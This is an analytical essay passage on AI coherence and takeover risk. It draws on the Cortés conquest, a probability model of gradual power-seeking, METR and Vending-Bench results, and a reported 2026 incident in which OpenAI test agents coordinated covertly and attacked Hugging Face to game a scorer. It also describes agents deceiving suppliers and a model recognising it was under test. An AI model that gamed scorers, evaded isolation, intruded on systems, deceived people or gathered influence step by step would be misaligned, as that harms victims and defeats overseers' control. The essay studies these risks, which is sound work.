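The moa could not exploit their hunters' lapses, so a contest between people is a better test. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from three early 16th-century conquests that a small and divided force can sometimes take over a much larger society. He wrote the post as an admitted amateur in history, but later read several books on the subject and kept his conclusions.

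Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force about twice as large to arrest him. Cortés had by then taken the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán. He left some of his men there, marched to the coast, defeated the other Spaniards and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the captain he had left in charge, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spanish. Cortés was besieged after he returned and lost many of his men while escaping.

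Cortés recovered because the people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in and joined him. According to Kokotajlo, by the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies, so Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took the city. Some towns remained loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to stay neutral, and others joined Cortés and later abandoned him.

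In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next one. He doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else combined until the end. Kokotajlo thinks an AI system could gain power in a similar way, perhaps by advising one human faction and eventually becoming the real ruler.

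Historians would object to calling this the victory of 500 Spaniards. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) rejects the ideas that a handful of exceptional men conquered the Americas and that they did so within a few years. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, who cites Restall's book, points out that Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples who looked for allies against the strongest local power. To the Tlaxcalans, the Spanish were useful newcomers in a war that Tlaxcala was already fighting.

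Disease also complicates the case. Smallpox reached Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés and killed great numbers of people before the final assault. Kokotajlo replies that it struck Cortés's allies as well, and that Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from an epidemic. Luck also mattered. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the Spaniards were nearly destroyed several times, and guesses that up to a dozen other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and starved.

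The Spaniards in Mexico were badly coordinated with one another, and their allies had aims of their own. But Cortés pursued one goal for two years through a mutiny against his own superiors, a military disaster and an epidemic. He even destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't go home. Kokotajlo suspects that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered. They agreed about whom to fight next, even when they disagreed about who should be in charge afterwards.

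The conquest is therefore good evidence that a group with poor internal coordination can defeat organised opponents, but it provides little evidence about whether a group with poor persistence can. It also gives some support to the scaffolding reading, because the Spaniards had decades of practice at conquest in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and Cortés used many methods from earlier expeditions. An equally quarrelsome group without those methods might have been killed soon after landing.

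### Accidents and plots

Sohl-Dickstein's main objection to the usual AI scenario is that incoherent systems would cause more familiar kinds of harm, like industrial accidents or misinformation. An accident can kill thousands of people, as a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal did in 1984. But investigators can find the fault and repair it without an adversary working against them.

In his 2026 replies to critics, Sohl-Dickstein added that if a model's errors are scattered, any wrong goals it pursues will tend to differ between copies and over time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance every day of spending that day on something harmful. About ten copies will misbehave on a typical day, each in its own way, which gives the company a steady stream of incidents to learn from. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance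 that training has given all 1,000 copies the same lasting harmful goal. The expected number of misbehaving copies is still ten a day, but the company will probably have no trouble, and if it does, it will face 1,000 copies acting together.

Most people would prefer the first case, and to that extent Sohl-Dickstein is right that scattered failures are safer. As he acknowledges, this doesn't apply to models whose training goals differ from what people want.

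Accidents also get larger as systems become more powerful. If a system becomes ten times as powerful and has half as many accidents, but each is ten times as large, the total damage is five times as great. The worst accident may be one that nobody survives to investigate, so the industrial comparison is reassuring only while each accident is small enough to learn from.

### Surviving resistance

A harder objection is that taking control from people requires an agent to succeed for a long time against opponents. A system that lost interest every few days would give them plenty of chances to stop it.

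How much this matters depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose two sides hold 1,000 units of strength between them, and the weaker side starts with only 10. They fight in rounds, and the loser of each round gives one unit to the winner until one side has everything. If the weaker side wins each round with probability p, its chance of ending up with everything is

(1 − r¹⁰)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰⁰), where r = (1 − p)/p

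(When p is exactly one half, the chance is simply 10/1,000.)

| Chance of winning each round | Chance of winning everything |
|---|---|
| 45% | practically zero |
| 50% | 1% |
| 51% | 33% |
| 55% | 87% |

An observer would often see failures from a side that wins 55 per cent of its rounds, but that side still usually wins everything because no single failure is fatal. This fits Kokotajlo's account of conquest, in which having a small advantage matters more than starting with a small force.

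If the weaker side must instead stake everything it has in each round, up to the amount it needs to win outright, its chance of winning everything falls to about 2 per cent. It still has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, but its first loss usually eliminates it.

An AI system that openly attacked people would be in something like the second position, since its developers could shut it down after one failed attempt. A system that gained influence gradually, by being useful to people who then defended it, would be closer to the first. Modest consistency could be enough for such a system if it kept a slight advantage and its failures didn't turn people against it.

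Existing institutions make even small advantages hard to keep. Grace points out that people with very bad aims mostly behave acceptably because it is in their interest. She expects such incentives to work less well on more capable creatures, but still to some extent. The rounds in the model are also independent, whereas real opponents learn. In the 1850s, Japan saw what Western navies could do, and within a few decades it had built a modern navy.

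Companies want systems that can finish long tasks. One commenter on the "Hot Mess" post remarks that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to work together and pursue complex goals for a long time to do anything useful. If so, developers will, for commercial reasons, build systems with much of the persistence that a takeover would need. That persistence won't necessarily serve a harmful goal, but a system trained not to give up on tasks might not give up on a harmful one either.

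### Does an unsteady agent have a reason to seek power?

Omohundro's chess-playing robot gathers resources because it will still want to play chess once it has them. It has less reason to do so if its goal might change. DragonGod therefore argues in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* that people who give up the assumption of fixed goals also have to rethink instrumental convergence. Any remaining drive towards power might look very different from the one in the older argument.

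Suppose an agent can spend 1 unit of effort now to gain influence that will be worth 3 units in five years, but only if it still has its present goal. If it keeps its goal from one year to the next with probability s, the influence is worth 3s⁵ units on average. When s is 0.9, that is 1.77 units, so the effort is worthwhile. The average falls to 0.98 when s is 0.8, slightly less than the effort spent, and to 0.09 when s is 0.5.

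A steady short-term goal isn't enough either. As Grace says, someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to get better at chess. The robot that resists being switched off must care about future games as well as this one.

One answer is that power is useful for goals the agent doesn't have yet. Many people save money without knowing what they will want in 20 years. Suppose the agent cares half as much about its future goals, whatever they are, as about its present one. Even with s at 0.5, the influence is then worth about 1.55, so the effort is justified. But this requires the agent to care about its future goals, as people generally do but an AI system might not.

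An agent may also simply like power, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind might achieve. DragonGod notes that fear, play and friendship helped animals survive and reproduce, and that animals now value these things for themselves. DragonGod uses this as evidence against fixed goals, but it also suggests how a taste for power could develop without a fixed goal. If gathering resources helped a model with many training tasks, training might leave it with a habit of gathering them, much as evolution left people with a liking for status. Amodei suggests that such a taste could also come from the fiction that models learn from.

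This second answer is stronger because it matches how people behave. Few people who want a promotion have worked out that it serves some final goal. The human case can't settle whether training produces such habits in AI systems, but a system without fixed goals may still seek power.

### Harm, extinction and lasting control

"Dangerous" can mean at least three things here, and they seem to require different amounts of coherence.

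Causing serious harm requires hardly any coherence. A lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel is pursuing no goal, but he can still kill a family because he is driving a lorry. An AI system that controlled a power grid or a hospital's records could likewise do great damage with one senseless act, so limiting its access may protect people better than making it less coherent.

Causing extinction as a by-product requires a consistent tendency across many acts, such as the hunger of the people who killed off the moa, but not a plan. Humans would be much harder to wipe out this way because they live on every continent, can eat almost anything, and would notice that they were dying. A slow by-product, such as pollution from automated industry, would give them time to respond, but a fast one might not. For example, an AI system could design a contagious disease for some limited purpose and then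 release it by mistake. This would require enough coherence to complete difficult biological work, but no lasting wish to harm anyone.

One participant in the debate about Sohl-Dickstein's essay thinks a messy superintelligence would probably endanger humanity's existence only if humans were a real threat to it. People don't waste energy hunting down every ant. This is a fair point about deliberate killing, but it is less reassuring about harm done as a by-product, because a person who clears a forest can destroy an ant species that lives nowhere else without hunting any.

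Lasting control seems to require the most coherence, particularly persistence and internal coordination. Cortés held one purpose long enough to take Tenochtitlán, but he didn't keep Mexico. Within about 15 years the Spanish crown had sent a viceroy to govern it. Even then, as the commenter on Kokotajlo's talk explains, the Spanish ruled largely through local elites and existing systems of tribute and labour, and direct control took far longer to establish. Spain held Mexico for three centuries, longer than any individual conqueror could have, by replacing its officials as they died or failed.

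Perfect consistency seems to matter much less for control. The Spanish crown often contradicted itself, for example by forbidding the enslavement of indigenous people and then allowing exceptions, yet it remained in power.

People could also lose control without any single agent taking it. A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* accepts that AI systems without strong coherence might slowly disempower people through their effects on the economy, over perhaps 20 to 40 years, although he expects someone to build a strongly coherent system well before then. Each firm might hand more decisions to machines because its rivals were doing so, and none of the machines would need to seek power. According to the *Notes*, Sohl-Dickstein himself has called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible risk. If people tried to take the decisions back, the firms that depended on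 these systems would probably resist, even if the systems put up no organised resistance themselves.

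## Can AI systems be coherent without human culture and institutions?

The Spanish crown kept control of Mexico long after Cortés died, because an institution can outlast the people in it. A newly trained AI system has no institution of its own. If the scaffolding reading is right that human coherence depends on culture and institutions, such a system might be very clever and still lack the persistence and internal coordination that lasting control seems to require.

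### A person without supports

If a clever woman had no upbringing, she would never learn to put up with boredom. If there were also no law, nobody could rely on a contract with her, so she would struggle to hire help or borrow money. With no reputation, she would lose nothing by letting people down, and with no organisation, her projects would stop when she fell ill. She would still want food, company, status and rest, but she would act on whichever she wanted most at the moment, so she might start building a boat every spring and never finish one.

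Grace's Stone Age genius had a similar problem with know-how. If coherence also comes from outside the individual, an AI system with a human-like bundle of drives and no society would know little and abandon most of what it started.

Real AI systems do have partial substitutes for human culture and institutions. Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, including project plans, contracts and advice on keeping resolutions. They then reward the models for completing tasks, much as parents reward a child for finishing her homework. The models can also keep notes, take instructions from other models acting as bosses, and exchange messages with copies of themselves acting as colleagues. Researchers have started to measure how well AI systems perform with these substitutes.

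### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to persistence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human expert rather than the model.

METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes humans. The model's horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

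In 2025 leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at 16 hours or more for the later Claude Mythos Preview. The 12-hour figure is more useful because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, and persistence requires both.

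A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. It doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could divide them.

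Some failures show a lack of skill rather than a lack of persistence. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and showed what looks like inconsistency only on the rest, where its results were mixed.

A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for work that one failure can ruin. Suppose each extra hour of a task's length added the same risk of failure. A model that completed half of all 12-hour tasks would then succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less, and would complete a 120-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

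METR's tasks also come with clearer instructions than most jobs and rarely involve other people. Success on them shows that a model can persist with a well-defined job that someone else has set, but not that it can keep a business going for a year.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this more directly. It gave each AI model a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. Each step is easy, so a model that fails has probably lost track of what it is doing. Each model had five attempts of up to 2,000 messages, and one person ran the same simulation for five hours.

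| Player | Average final worth | Worst attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | (one attempt) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model beat the person on average but sold nothing in some attempts. Most breakdowns began with a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the model tried to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person could have waited until the afternoon. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats of legal action, cutting the deadline from 30 days to one second. In its worst attempt, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action instead of taking it.

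Notes helped the models less than one might expect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread any of them, though writing them may have helped it reason. The person wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers, which a shopkeeper needs to look up. The Mesopotamian tablets worked because an official read them and demanded the missing days, but nobody did this for the models.

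A short memory doesn't explain the breakdowns either. Each model could see only the most recent part of its history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory. Removing the daily fee didn't raise its sales, because it tended to let day after day pass without doing anything.

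Models have improved a great deal since then. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since released *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a full year. It adds suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries and customers who want refunds (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average year-end balances, again from a start of $500.

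| Model | Developer | Final balance (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, or four times the best model's balance, but nobody has played the full year to check. The gap may also have little to do with coherence, since a model can stay on task all year and still bargain badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test that covers several sites, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

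In the newest result, from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a vending-machine test, according to 新智元's Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It had recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed small orders, so it lost the wholesale discount. Its suspicions were partly right, because the test does contain dishonest suppliers. But human shopkeepers don't usually have to question whether their shop is real, and a model that questions this may behave differently in a real shop.

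### Bosses, laws and reputations

People often stay on task because a manager checks on them, and developers can put one AI agent in charge of another. A trial in a newspaper office suggests that this supervision isn't always enough. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Anthropic and Wall Street Journal journalists gave one agent a shop with $1,000 and made a second agent the shop's chief executive. The shop bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

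A supervisor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the worker. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of its jobs, and an independent checker misses one mistake in ten. Only 1 per cent of jobs then go wrong. If the checker is a copy of the same model and misses eight mistakes in ten, because it misjudges the same things, the figure is 8 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

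Law and reputation are harder to replace. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September 2026 deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A human shopkeeper who did this would risk being sued and losing suppliers.

Culture and institutions make people both more consistent and more honest. Fear of losing customers, for example, makes a shopkeeper open on time and deal honestly. Training can apparently give AI systems much of this consistency without the honesty. Grok's policy was an external support that made a model's conduct more consistent but less honest.

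### The Hugging Face incident

Copies of one model can also support each other, as colleagues do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

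The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and hoped to learn more about it from Hugging Face's systems. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave reasons connected with the scorer, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully.

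The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI used no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore worked for days on a problem that didn't exist. Coordination within a group doesn't guarantee good judgement, especially when every member makes the same mistake.

The agents nevertheless organised themselves quickly. One agent that was running out of its allotted resources passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent then directed hundreds of others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that it had started. Agents named owners for shared projects and let others pause or veto a step. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even given a very long time.

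The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Others overwrote each other's work or impersonated one another by accident. The investigators relied heavily on an AI model to read the records, and they warn that its summaries may make the agents look better coordinated than they were.

Even so, this is striking evidence against the strongest scaffolding argument. The East India Company's captains traded for themselves, and communes need to demand sacrifices from members to keep freeloaders out. These AI agents had no pay, contracts or shared upbringing in the human sense, yet the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. Some even ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

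Human culture was still involved. Owners, vetoes and handover notes are office habits that the agents presumably learned from human writing. The agents also started to build a small culture of their own. A later group found the message board and adopted an earlier group's method of proving who had written a message.

### A common purpose or the same reaction?

Seven hundred copies of one model that attack a company together may share only a way of reacting, whereas seven hundred people who did so would probably share a cause. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and all or nearly all of them had tasks from the same test. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but this was more like one decision repeated hundreds of times than 533 separate decisions.

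Parallel inventions support this explanation. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another did the same, apparently without having seen the first. Before the board, agents had left messages in another system, which OpenAI replaced on 6 July, erasing everything they had written. New agents started work the following evening, and within a day they had invented two more ways to leave messages. They had inherited nothing from the earlier agents except the same model and a similar situation.

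In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot. One reader suggested a common, simpler explanation, that each agent was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication useful. That explains most of the behaviour, but not the division of labour, in which agents did different things because others asked them to. An agent that cared only about its own task would have no reason to risk failing it for others.

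Some of these sacrifices were small. Agents often volunteered after concluding that they had already spoiled their own chances, and one reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Others gave up more, after other agents pressured them. A researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which could explain their readiness to help, but the investigators didn't look into it.

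Most likely, the copies' shared habit of helping one another and their strong drive to pass the test produced a common project without a common long-term aim. There is no evidence that the agents' actions against Hugging Face served any aim beyond passing the test, though the investigators did not study whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Whether the agents had a lasting aim hardly mattered to the victim, but it matters a great deal for predicting what such agents will do next, because such a project should end when the test does, while a lasting aim could reappear in a different setting.

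### Shared flaws and missing supports

Similarity makes copies easy to coordinate, but it also removes a safeguard that human groups have. If 700 people take part in a crime and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 99.9 per cent. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part, but very few let such concerns limit what they did.

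The similarity between copies of a model can also help the people in charge. If every copy misreads a delivery date, one correction to the model can fix them all. A developer who finds a dangerous habit in one copy learns something about thousands of others, whereas the East India Company's directors learned little about their other captains from catching a dishonest one.

Developers can also take scaffolding away, which is much harder to do to a society. They can delete an agent's notes, cut its links to other agents or end its run. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. But taking away a support may not work for long if the agents can build another, as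 when the message board reappeared after 6 July.

Grace's point about rights and positions concerns a slower route to power. A lawyer who works well for ten years gains savings, clients and a good reputation, and each makes the next step easier. If an AI system did the same work, the fees would by default go to its owner. Grace doubts that AI systems will usually receive wages, since they don't need wages to motivate them. Without legal rights, they would also find it harder to trade or take part in politics.

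Grace sees trust as another obstacle. Employers can't tell what an AI system's values are, so where trust matters they may prefer a person with simpler tools, even if the system would do the job slightly better. This would limit even a persistent system, because persistence doesn't help much if nobody lets the system start a career. She mentions one way around this, in which a system that writes advertisements might earn nothing from them but word them so that they also serve its own ends.

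These barriers depend on people maintaining them and on AI systems respecting them. The agents in July entered Hugging Face's systems without any right to do so. People may also willingly give positions to AI systems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own businesses and run them in the real world. Several of these businesses have lost money, including one for same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. If such a business did well, its owners would have a reason to give the model more money and freedom. A reputation for reliability would then bring an AI system some of the benefits it brings a person.
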